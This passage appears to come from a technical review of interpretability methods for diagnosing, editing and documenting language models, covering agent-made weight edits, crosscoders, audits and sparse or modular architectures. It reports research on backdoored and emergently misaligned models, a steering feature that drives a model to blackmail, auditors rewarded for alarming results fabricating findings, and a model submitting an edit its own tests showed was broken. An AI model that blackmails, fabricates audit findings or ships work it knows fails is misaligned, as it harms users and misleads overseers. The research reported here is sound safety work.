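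A feature's label is a poor guide to what steering with it will do. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, asked a language model what colour grass is and found two features that both seemed to mean "green". They were active on the same word of the prompt, in similar layers, and both promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

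The two features differ in which later features they affect. The inactive-looking one affects features for colour codes in web pages, while the other affects features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". Goel and colleagues therefore asked the model for the hex value of green, a question on which the inactive-looking feature should matter. When they suppressed that feature, the answer changed from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue.

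They then tested whether such connections help in general. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the answer to a particular prompt, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the candidates. They scored the position $r$ that it gave the right feature among $n$ candidates as:

$$\text{normalised rank} = \frac{r-1}{n-1}$$

A perfect ranking scores 0 and random guessing averages 0.5. The model scored 0.457 when given only the texts that activated each feature, which researchers usually use to label features. When also given the connections and the favoured output words, it scored 0.355, which in a group of five means ranking the right feature between second and third on average. This is an improvement, but the test covered only ten groups, and a maintainer would still have to try the candidates one by one.

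The same team looked for features that could push Claude Haiku 4.5 into blackmail in a scenario where it normally refuses. Of several features related to desperation, strengthening one produced blackmail, and it was the only one whose connections suggested acting on desperation rather than talking about it. Monitoring that feature would take less work than monitoring the whole group, if the result holds in other scenarios.

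### An AI agent edits the weights

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent do the diagnosis and repair. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, better at mathematics without training it. Astra could inspect the weights with Python programs and run up to 50 forward passes, each on a batch of problems or texts. It changed 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

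Astra concluded that the model was getting stuck in loops, repeating the same few lines until it ran out of tokens. This happened on 93% of the MATH-500 problems before the edit and on 33% afterwards. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reconstructs the edit from the published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with some useful reasoning and a looping version of it. It ran them through the model, averaged the activations for each kind, and took the difference between the averages as the loop direction $u$.

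An MLP's output is a weighted sum of the columns $w_j$ of its last matrix, and each column points partly along $u$. Astra changed the columns in two layers like this:

$$w_j \rightarrow w_j - \alpha\,(u \cdot w_j)\,u$$

If a column's component along the loop direction is 0.2, setting $\alpha$ to 1 removes it, and setting $\alpha$ to 6 changes it to −1.0, so the column pushes the model away from looping. On practice problems, removing the direction from every column raised accuracy from about 9% to 33%, and increasing $\alpha$ to 3 raised it to 48%. The same treatment with a random direction gave only 12.5%, so the choice of direction mattered. The final edit used $\alpha = 6$ on the 64 columns in each layer that contributed most to looping, and accuracy reached 55%. Each column has 1,024 weights, so the edit covered 131,072 weights in total.

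All the changed columns move along the same direction, so the edit to each matrix is $u v^{\top}$ for some list of numbers $v$. This has the same form as a ROME edit, and the task of choosing $v$ is similar too. ROME looks for a change that affects one key and leaves the others nearly alone. Barry wrote the corresponding requirement for loops as a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. For the MLP's internal activations $h_t$ at token $t$, it looks for the smallest $v$ that satisfies:

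$$v \cdot h_t \leq -\delta \ \text{ on looping tokens}, \qquad |v \cdot h_t| \leq \varepsilon \ \text{ on productive tokens}$$

The first condition requires a push of at least $\delta$ away from looping, and the second limits the disturbance to normal reasoning. No $v$ met every condition, so the program penalised violations. Astra had spent 15 minutes finding $u$ and about eight hours choosing $v$. Barry's solver needed a couple of runs of about a minute each, changed an eighth as many weights, and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same tests. When Barry also replaced Astra's direction with one from a simple repetition detector, but kept the two layers Astra had picked, the score was 47.8%.

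### Was the model broken?

Qwen3.5-0.8B has a "thinking" mode, in which it writes out long reasoning before it answers. Its developers leave this mode off by default and warn that it makes the model prone to loops. Takehi and colleagues had turned it on. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes a GitHub user's rerun of the test. With thinking on, the user got nearly the same low score as Takehi's team. With thinking off, the unedited model scored 44–52%, depending on how the user counted answers, and only 6 of 2,000 answers reached the token limit. At a much lower limit of 8,000 tokens, it scored 30%.

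Jonathan Coletti ran both versions of the model in both modes. The results on MATH-500 were:

| Model | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.4% | 45.8% |
| Edited by Astra | 50.2% | 43.6% |

In Qwen's recommended mode, the edit made the model slightly worse. Its score on MATH-500 fell by 2.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 4.3), and its scores on school mathematics and instruction following fell by less.

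Takehi and colleagues replied that turning thinking off avoids the loops but doesn't fix the weights. This is fair, since someone may want to use the thinking mode, and the edited model with thinking on had the best score of the four. The repair also raised the score on IFEval, an instruction-following test that Astra had not practised on, from 21.0% to 62.3%. Still, a maintainer would normally try a different setting before editing the weights, and turning thinking off gave most of the gain.

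According to the paper, the edit let the model finish answers it could already work out but did not make it better at mathematics. A comparison with Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, supports this. That model rarely loops, so looping was not holding it back, and Astra's edits raised its score only from 6.8% to 7.7% at most.

*Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) notes that each budget of forward passes was run only once, and that a larger budget didn't always help. The instruction-following score was 49.0% with 10 passes and 39.9% with 25. Nobody knows how much a second run would differ. *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the successful run took 20.3 hours, nearly five of them lost to a service outage. The experiment did not establish any advantage over ordinary training in speed, cost or results.

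### Repair without much understanding

The Qwen repair does not show that Astra could understand a language model just by reading its weights. The title of Takehi and colleagues' post refers to reading weights "natively", and in some of their experiments Astra was given only a printout of a network's weights and did name the game the network had learned to play. But *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026) separates those experiments from the Qwen repair. The networks that Astra read without tools had between 17,000 and 172,000 weights. For every language model it wrote Python programs, and to repair Qwen it also ran the model repeatedly.

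Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that Astra did what a competent researcher would have done. It wrote looping and normal texts, took the difference, and cut down the weights responsible. Software that strips refusals out of open models already works similarly. Goedecke compares direct weight editing to altering a compiled program, which is possible, but it is usually better to change the source code and recompile or, for a model, to change the training.

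This comparison seems right for developers who control the training, but many maintainers don't. A company that uses someone else's open model has the weights but no source to go back to. For that company, an agent that can do a competent researcher's work overnight is useful even if a person could do the same work.

The repair explains little about the loops, though. It shows that activity along a direction rises during loops and that reversing the direction in two layers stops most of them. It doesn't show what starts a loop, why a third of the answers still hit the limit, or what else the direction does, which might explain the small losses with thinking off. Another of the MIT experiments suggests that the weights alone revealed little. Astra was given pairs of Gemma models in which one model flattered its users, and in all four attempts it failed to tell from the weights which one did.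 It picked the right model in all three pairs only after it could see attention patterns on texts of its choice, and random guesses would do that well one time in eight.

An experiment with a known fault separates diagnosis from repair more clearly. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of Qwen3.5-27B with strong noise, after which the copy could no longer solve anything. They gave the copy to an undamaged Qwen3.5-27B and told it that some values were corrupt, but not which ones. It first identified the earliest layers as the likely source, because activations in the copy grew with depth, and its first edits failed. It then found the damaged matrix, in layer 30, by comparing the largest weight in each output matrix with the typical one. The ratio was 1,397 in that matrix and no higher than 162 in any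 other.

Its repair capped extreme values in that matrix, but also in 19 healthy ones. Fan and colleagues tested the parts of the repair separately on 200 new problems:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Undamaged model | 58.5% |
| Damaged copy | 0% |
| Whole repair | 33.0% |
| Only the change to the matrix in layer 30 | 55.0% |

The unnecessary changes lost 22 points. A programmer reviewing this patch would have asked what the other 19 changes were for, and testing each part alone would have answered the question. The damage was so extreme, like a burnt component on a circuit board, that diagnosing and repairing it didn't require knowing what the matrix normally does. A bias or false belief that a model acquired in training wouldn't stand out by the size of its weights.

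Fan and colleagues also let the same model edit its own healthy weights. In one session, it measured a direction that separated its finished answers from those that ran out of tokens, weakened it slightly in layer 8, and gained 1.1 points on 490 new problems. In another, it raised one constant by the same amount in every layer of a certain type and gained 6.6 points, more than it had from the targeted edit, which came with a diagnosis. The smaller models did much worse. The 9-billion-weight version added random noise to its weights and submitted the result despite poor results in its own tests, reducing its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

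### Testing a changed model

Fan and colleagues' sessions included something close to a regression test. The edited and unedited models answered the same problems with the same random seeds, and the agent saw how many answers had changed in each direction. In the last test of the layer 8 edit, 14 wrong answers became right and 4 right answers became wrong. An average would show only the net gain of ten. In ordinary software, four newly failing tests would usually hold up a release until somebody had looked at them.

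Some of a model's answers change between runs even without an edit. If a model gets a problem right 80% of the time, one of two independent runs will be right and the other wrong in $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2$, or 32%, of cases. Using the same seed helps only until the two outputs first differ by a token. A maintainer therefore needs several answers to each problem, and should compare how many problems go from right to wrong after an edit with how many do so when the old model is run again. For their final evaluation, Fan and colleagues took eight answers to each of the 490 problems.

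Rare damage is harder to find. If an edited model passes 500 varied tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%, because a model with that rate would pass all 500 with probability $(1 - 0.006)^{500}$, or about 0.05. In a product with a million conversations a day, that would be 6,000 failures a day. Programmers have the same problem, but they can read the code to see which cases a change could affect, and test only those. Explanations of a network could narrow the tests in the same way if they reliably showed what else uses a feature. At present, maintainers can use them to decide what to test first, as with the connections of the two "green" features, but not to rule out the other tests.

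The failures so far give a fair idea of what tests of a change should include. Tests of an edited fact should cover both the facts that follow from it and those that resemble it, and the model should write its answers without help. Maintainers should test a repaired model in every mode that customers use, including those where it had no fault. If the repair has several parts, they should check that each one is needed.

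Retraining on better data can alter every weight, so it needs the same tests and possibly more. Unlike the narrow methods, it can add an ability the model never had, which Astra could not do for Gemma, and it can teach the consequences of a fact along with the fact if the data contain them. It also fixes the cause when the data are at fault, as with the mistranslated examples that led Claude Opus 4.6 to reply in Russian. Retraining is usually the better repair when the developer has the data and can afford the training run. Deleting features makes more sense when balanced examples don't exist, and steering makes more sense when the change only has to last for a test.

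A small edit is easier to undo than a retraining run, however. Takehi and colleagues published theirs as an exact list of changed weights, and Maier notes that an engineer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, has already rebuilt the edited model and rerun its tests. Anyone who finds a regression can remove the edit, or try one layer's changes without the other's to narrow down the cause, much as programmers do with a faulty patch. A developer can undo a retraining run by going back to the earlier version of the model, but would lose all the run's improvements too.

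## Do explanations stay valid when the model is retrained?

After retraining, a maintainer has a new model and notes about the old one. When programmers update software, a version-control tool lists the changed lines, and comments on the unchanged functions usually stay true. The same comparison between two versions of a network may list billions of slightly different weights without showing whether the neuron that Shone and Dunlap found adding "John" still does so.

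Notes explaining a model's parts stay useful after retraining only if those parts keep their functions, and how likely that is depends on the kind of update. Fine-tuning starts from the old weights, so each neuron at least begins with its old function. When a model is trained again from a different random seed, the number that determines its starting weights, maintainers have no reason to expect the same neuron to have the same function. A new architecture may not have a corresponding neuron at all.

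### Fine-tuning the same model

Most chatbots start as a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and developers then fine-tune it on conversations. If the chat version keeps the base model's features, one autoencoder can work for both. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports a test of this on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The test replaced activations in both versions with reconstructions from an autoencoder trained only on the base version. Loss rose by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model, so the autoencoder fitted the chat version almost as well as the base version, but it fitted neither closely. If the loss is in nats, a rise of 0.863 typically cuts the probability of the correct token to about 42% of its former value. The test also used ordinary web text, where a chat model would be expected to differ least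 from its base.

OpenAI relied on the same kind of transfer in a much larger model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the base version of GPT-4o and then used to interpret fine-tuned versions in conversation. Emergent misalignment means that narrow training on bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* partly repeats the work on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers trained an autoencoder on the original model and fine-tuned a copy on harmful data, such as bad medical advice. They ran both models on the same prompts, averaged each model's activations, and compared the difference with the autoencoder's features. Features for villains and gaslighting were stronger in the fine-tuned copy. The old labels therefore helped explain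 a new fault, but an autoencoder trained before an update can only show changes in concepts it already contains.

Probes need a separate check because fine-tuning can change the size of their readings even when the directions they measure keep their meaning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, cite earlier work in which directions that influence behaviour persisted through fine-tuning. But they also found that the chat version of Gemma represents shared concepts with larger activations than the base version does. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when a probe's reading passes 1, and fine-tuning makes all the readings 20% larger. A harmless text that used to score 0.9 now scores 1.08 and sets off the alarm.

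### Training again from scratch

Far less carries over to a model trained from a new seed, at least at the level of individual neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds, measuring how closely the activations of every pair of neurons from different models matched over 100 million tokens. Only 1–5% of neurons consistently had a counterpart that was active on the same inputs. A maintainer with notes on 10,000 neurons could therefore reuse the notes on only 100 to 500 of them, after finding each one's counterpart in the new model. The neurons with counterparts usually had clear interpretations. Some had general functions, such as switching off attention heads or changing the model's uncertainty about the next token.

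*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five such models through training. Recurring neurons appeared early and grew more common, especially in the deeper layers, and over 80% of them still recurred at later checkpoints saved during the same run. Ablating them made the models' predictions clearly worse. So the neurons whose labels are most likely to last also matter to the output, but they are a minority.

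Both studies look for one-to-one matches, so they miss a function that one neuron performs in one model and three neurons share in another. Networks trained on modular addition looked almost identical once researchers grouped the neurons by frequency. Notes about a group of neurons or a procedure may therefore stay valid for longer than notes about individual neurons.

A new architecture can even change what kinds of parts a network has. In Cammarata's image classifier, design changes meant to help deep layers learn also made the neurons readable, so careful notes on the old network's mixtures would describe things that the new one doesn't contain. A larger model of the same family also has more neurons to describe, according to inneratom-ai's counts.

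Some descriptions of procedures carry over from one model to another. The steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin appeared in both Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, models from different companies. But researchers looked for those steps in Llama because they had already seen them in Claude, and nobody seems to have measured what share of one model's documented procedures also appears in a model with a different architecture. For now, descriptions of an old model can save some searching in a new one, but they are only hypotheses about how it works.

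### One dictionary for two versions

A maintainer who has both versions can compare them directly. The crosscoder, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It reads both models' activations for the same text and rebuilds each from a shared dictionary:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

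Entry $j$ has a single strength $f_j$ but two directions, one per model, and $b$ is a fixed offset. If the two directions have similar lengths, both models use the concept. If the base direction has shrunk to zero, the entry is "chat-only" and looks like something that fine-tuning added. Comparing the lengths would therefore be a convenient way to list what fine-tuning changed.

Minder and colleagues showed that the log can list changes that never happened. The original crosscoder keeps its descriptions short by adding a penalty for each entry:

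$$\lambda f_j \left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, with $f_j = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.8$. Recording it for the base model would add 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 to the penalty but reduce the squared error by only 0.3² = 0.09. Training therefore shrinks the base direction to zero, and the concept appears to be new in the chat model even though both models have it.

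The other false difference arises when the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a chat-only entry and a base-only entry that are active on the same texts. The penalty adds the two lengths either way, so it is no larger for two entries than for one. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with both entries pointing in exactly the same direction.

Their check, called latent scaling, asks how much of a supposedly chat-only direction is present in the base model after all. It finds the multiple $\beta$ of the entry's chat contribution that best fits each model's activations, then takes the ratio:

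$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

A ratio near 0 means that the concept belongs to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. The concept in the example has a ratio of 0.3. Computing the ratio separately for what the crosscoder rebuilt and for what it missed shows which of the two faults occurred.

Minder and colleagues also changed the training with a version called BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries across a batch of texts. Splitting a concept now uses two places instead of one, and nothing pushes a weak direction to zero. They trained both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Most of the original crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only entries failed the check, while most of those from the new version passed. Many of the entries that passed were easy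 to interpret, such as one for false statements by the user and several for different reasons to refuse a request. About 40% were mainly active on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's.

To test whether the entries affect the chat model's predictions, the team added their contributions to the base model's activations and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. They then measured how much this closed the gap between the resulting predictions and the real chat model's. With BatchTopK, the half of the 3,176 top-ranked entries that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens measured, compared with 6% for the other half. In the original crosscoder, they could not use the same ranking to identify the entries that affected predictions most.

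Even the corrected log is incomplete. Over full answers, the part of the activations the crosscoder failed to rebuild held at least as much of the difference as the dictionary did. A crosscoder also can't show whether fine-tuning created a concept or made an old one active on different texts. This makes a maintainer's job harder, because a new concept needs a new label, while an old one needs its existing label corrected.

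### The same neurons, before and after

Using neurons avoids some of these problems, because fine-tuning normally keeps the same set of neurons and nobody has to train a dictionary. In their second study, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version. The fine-tuned models had several kinds of planted faults. Some had backdoors, meaning behaviour that appears only after a trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, or had learned a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs seemed unrelated to the trait.

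They found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training. Minder and colleagues cite several studies that agree, in which fine-tuning mostly strengthened or reweighted existing parts of the model, but they consider the evidence inconclusive. If fine-tuning generally works this way, a note on what a neuron adds to the output should often remain correct after an update. A list of the behaviours that use the neuron will probably become outdated, because new behaviour comes from putting existing neurons to new uses.

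The comparison also helped to find faults. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the test used 68 adapters, small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a model. Hidden behaviours, such as false beliefs or assumptions about the user's gender, were present in 58, and 10 were clean. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each faulty model three times with each of three sets of tools, without knowing what the training had been. It was right 40% of the time with only the model's outputs, 61% when it could also steer the model along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, and 75% when it had neuron readings as well.

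One model brought up Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared. The auditor with neuron readings still identified it all three times.

Steering along the changed directions accounted for 21 points of the improvement, and reading neurons for 14. Keeping the old version of a model is therefore useful even to a maintainer who has no labels. But the conditions were favourable, because each adapter had a narrow purpose. A commercial update deliberately changes thousands of things, and the largest change may be harmless. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the answers, using descriptions of the training. The percentages cover only the faulty models, so they don't show how often the auditors reported faults in clean ones.

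An auditor primed to find problems risks making false accusations. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) found that auditors rewarded for worrying findings learned to make them up. The training had to include models without planted faults to keep false alarms rare.

Shone and Dunlap's other case study concerns unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A maintainer who sees a low score on a test of that knowledge should therefore record only that the model no longer answers the questions, not that the knowledge is gone. Hidden knowledge could return at the next update. 新智元 describes an earlier experiment in which further training on some supposedly deleted facts brought back others.

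### Notes that can outlast a version

Tigges and colleagues have published an atlas of neuron descriptions for a Qwen model, along with their methods for testing the descriptions. It is probably the closest thing so far to reference documentation for a network's parts. To use such an atlas across versions, a maintainer would need to store each description with its tests, including texts that should not activate the neuron, so that software can rerun the tests after an update.

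Each entry also has to identify the exact version it describes and keep separate what activates the part, what the part adds, and which behaviours depend on it, because these can change independently. If the part is a dictionary entry, the dictionary belongs in the record too, since training another one may not produce the same entry. The checks then depend on the claim and the update:

| Claim in the record | After fine-tuning | After a new seed or architecture |
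|---|---|---|
| What a neuron adds | Compare its output weights and test a sample | Look for a counterpart |
| When it is active | Rerun the tests, adding texts like the new training data | Look for a counterpart |
| The threshold of a monitor | Reset it on fresh examples | Train the probe again |
| Which behaviours depend on a part | Repeat the interventions | Start again |
| Which procedure the model follows | Repeat the interventions | Treat the old account as a hypothesis |
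| That nothing else uses a part, or that a behaviour is gone | Search again | Search again |

The claims in the last row need the most work, because a few stored tests can't confirm them and any update can make them false. They are also the claims a safe repair depends on. A maintainer who switched off a feature last year because only one behaviour used it can't assume that is still true.

Two searches of an unchanged model can return different circuits. Maintainers can measure this variation by running the analysis twice on the old version before attributing a different result to an update. Only a larger difference is evidence that the model has changed.

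Small changes can also add up even if the model passes every check against the previous version. If a neuron's activations correlate at 0.95 from each version to the next and the changes are unrelated, the correlation after ten updates is about 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. Each comparison would show little change, but the neuron's description could be well out of date. The new version therefore has to pass the tests written for the version on which somebody first described the neuron, and the maintainer has to keep a working copy of that version.

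## Can models be built to be readable, or converted into code?

Design changes accidentally made an image classifier's neurons clearer, but some researchers set out to make models readable. They restrict what a network can learn, divide it into replaceable modules, or convert it into a program. Any of these could spare a maintainer from reconstructing undocumented abstractions, but the drawbacks are serious and most of the successes are small.

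### Forcing a model to use named concepts

A concept bottleneck model has to make its prediction through concepts that people named beforehand. Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of grading arthritis from a medical image $x$:

$$\hat y = f(g(x))$$

The first part, $g$, gives a score to each named concept, such as bone spurs. The second part, $f$, predicts the severity of the arthritis from those scores alone. Developers can train $f$ on the true concept labels, train it on the scores that $g$ produces, or train both parts together. All three versions were about as accurate as ordinary networks. A doctor who sees that the model has wrongly reported bone spurs can correct that score, and $f$ will recompute the severity.

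A score can carry information that its name doesn't mention. Suppose $g$ and $f$ train together, and $g$ learns to give bone spurs a score of 0.80 when the joint is also narrow and 0.95 when it isn't. Both scores mean that spurs are present, but $f$ can also use the difference to infer whether the joint is narrow, which has no score of its own. Researchers call this leakage. A doctor who changed 0.80 to 1 would also unknowingly change what $f$ infers about the joint.

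*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) found that the parts of the input that affected the concept scores did not correspond to anything meaningful. Ordinary training requires the numbers behind a concept to predict it, but doesn't stop them from carrying other information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes also training the model to predict those numbers from the concept, which discourages them from carrying other information.

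Early versions also needed people to label every concept in every training example. According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), developers can now avoid this labeling by using models trained on images and text, usually CLIP. The meaning of a concept then depends on what that model associates with its name. Most of this work concerns image classification, where people can list the relevant concepts in advance. Making such a list for a general chatbot seems infeasible.

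### Removing most of the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restricted the network's connections and let it learn its own concepts. The OpenAI team trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained. A neuron with few connections is easier to trace, and the network is less able to spread one concept over many neurons.

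They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it while the rest of the model was held at its average activation. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Performance on a task dropped sharply when they switched off its circuit and left the rest of the model running.

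One circuit closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. After `print('hello`, the next token should be `')`, and after `print("hello` it should be `")`. Two neurons in the first MLP process the opening token. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark, so it detects where the string begins. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second.

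Suppose the head's attention score is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at four other tokens. The share of attention that goes to the mark is then

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 4} \approx 0.97$$

If the second neuron is −1 there and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs −0.97, which favours a single mark. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons or other individual channels) and 9 connections. A programmer might well have written the same procedure. However, the circuit's main parts have 41 connections in total, so they may also do other work.

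Another circuit decides whether a list should end with `]` or, if it is inside another list, with `]]`. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and compares the result with a threshold. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 100 tokens they give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The explanation correctly predicted a fault on new inputs, which is better evidence for a maintainer than a small diagram.

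Sparsity makes a model of a given total size worse at predicting code. To match an ordinary model, a sparse one needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, both in training and in use. This is partly because its nonzero weights are scattered, while chips are fastest at multiplying dense blocks of numbers. An H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks, but only about 60 trillion otherwise. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult.

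A sparse model could help to explain an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained some sparse models alongside an ordinary model, with extra layers that translated activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark (single or double) and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. They call these results preliminary.

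### Readable circuits can be wrong

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, but the search could find circuits for things the model didn't do. Drori invented a nonsensical task in which "when rita went to the woods," should continue with "when", and the same sentence about Leo should continue with "is". A circuit of about 30 nodes got more than 95% of the answers right, while a circuit for the sensible task of choosing "she" or "he" needed about 10.

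Some nodes also changed their function when the rest of the network was turned off. In one circuit, a node distinguished questions from statements, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence did not differ between the two.

In a third test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. Many of the circuits just output the pronoun for the opposite gender to the second name, which fails when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences, so it must have been using another method.

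Drori blames the search method and does not conclude that sparse training is a mistake. Unlike OpenAI's search, Drori's set unused nodes to zero instead of to their average values. Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though these would have had about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. A commenter on the post suggests a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which nodes outside the circuit to switch off. A circuit that works only because errors elsewhere cancel out should then fail.

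In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights rather than circuits. They set a weight to zero, collected the passages where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. For example, if removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010, and restoring it under the rule leaves a rise of 0.002, the rule accounts for 80% of the effect. To pass, a rule had to account for at least 75% of the effect, and restoring the weight everywhere else could recover no more than 25%. They repeated the test on ten sets of new text.

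| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable short rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but most of the remaining weights in OpenAI's model still have no reliable rule describing when they matter. Even with such a rule, a maintainer would need to know more about a weight before changing it.

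### Dividing a network into modules

Software engineering researchers have tried to give networks the replaceable parts that programs have. In 2020, Rangeet Pan and Hridesh Rajan split classifiers of small images, such as handwritten digits, into one module per class. The module for "3" keeps the parts of the network that matter for recognising a 3. They reused modules in new combinations and replaced individual ones without retraining, and the resulting classifiers were at least as accurate as ordinary ones.

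However, the modules overlapped a great deal. *Modularizing while Training* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports that modules from an earlier method by Pan and Rajan kept 76.21% of the network's weights. A maintainer who edited one module would probably change weights that other modules also contain.

Qi and colleagues therefore encouraged separation during training. They worked with image classifiers made of kernels, which are groups of weights that detect local patterns, and added two terms to the usual loss:

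$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \alpha L_{\text{cohesion}} + \beta L_{\text{coupling}}$$

The cohesion term penalises the model when pictures of the same class use different kernels, and the coupling term penalises it when different classes share kernels. If the finished module for cats uses kernels 1, 2 and 3, and the one for dogs uses 3, 4 and 5, they share one of five kernels, so their overlap is 0.2.

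The average module kept 14.58% of the kernels, and accuracy fell by 1.13 percentage points. But ten modules of that size would total 146% of the network's kernels, so some kernels must be shared. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024) adds that the extra machinery doubles the training time and that the modules can duplicate entire layers.

A network divided into modules can be about as accurate as the original and still make different decisions. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) tested inputs close to the boundary between two classes, where a small change can alter the answer. Transformers that classify text mostly kept their decisions after division, but vision models often did not, and image classifiers have been the main subject of work on modules. A maintainer should compare the two versions on borderline cases before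 replacing the original.

These modules are also divided by the network's answers rather than by its intermediate concepts. A "cat" module narrows down where to look for a fault in recognising cats, but it does not show whether the network relies on ears, fur or the background.

Researchers divide language models in different ways. In *EMO* (2026), a mixture-of-experts model must use a common pool of experts for all the tokens in a document. Groups of experts came to specialise in subject areas, and they remained effective when researchers kept only a small fraction of the experts. The full model did as well as standard mixture-of-experts models. *Mixture of Training* (Sabry, Augenstein and colleagues, 2026) builds a 1.3-billion-weight model by training blocks of consecutive layers separately and then joining them. The result could match a model trained in one piece, but only by processing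 more text in total. These blocks are easy to train and replace, but they may not have a purpose that anyone can describe.

### Turning a network into a program

In *Opening the AI black box* (2024), Michaud, Liao and colleagues automatically converted small recurrent networks into Python. A recurrent network reads one item at a time and carries a list of numbers forward as its memory. The method expresses that memory as whole numbers and looks for simple formulas that update it. It produced working programs for 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks.

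In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) restricted a transformer during training so that whatever it learned could be written out as a program. Its variables take one of a fixed set of values, and each attention head selects positions outright instead of taking a weighted average over them. The programs can be long, but programmers can find errors in them with ordinary code analysis tools. On small tasks such as sorting and finding names in text, these models did about as well as standard transformers of similar size.

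*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for converting transformers into code without training them specially for it. RASP is a small programming language whose operations match those of a transformer: selecting positions, combining information from them, and transforming the result. The method first replaces one of the network's operations with a simpler approximation, then translates the modified network into an equivalent program. This program is enormous because it has a variable for every path through the network. The method then removes every part it can without changing the program's answers much, and replaces tables of learned numbers with simple operations where possible.

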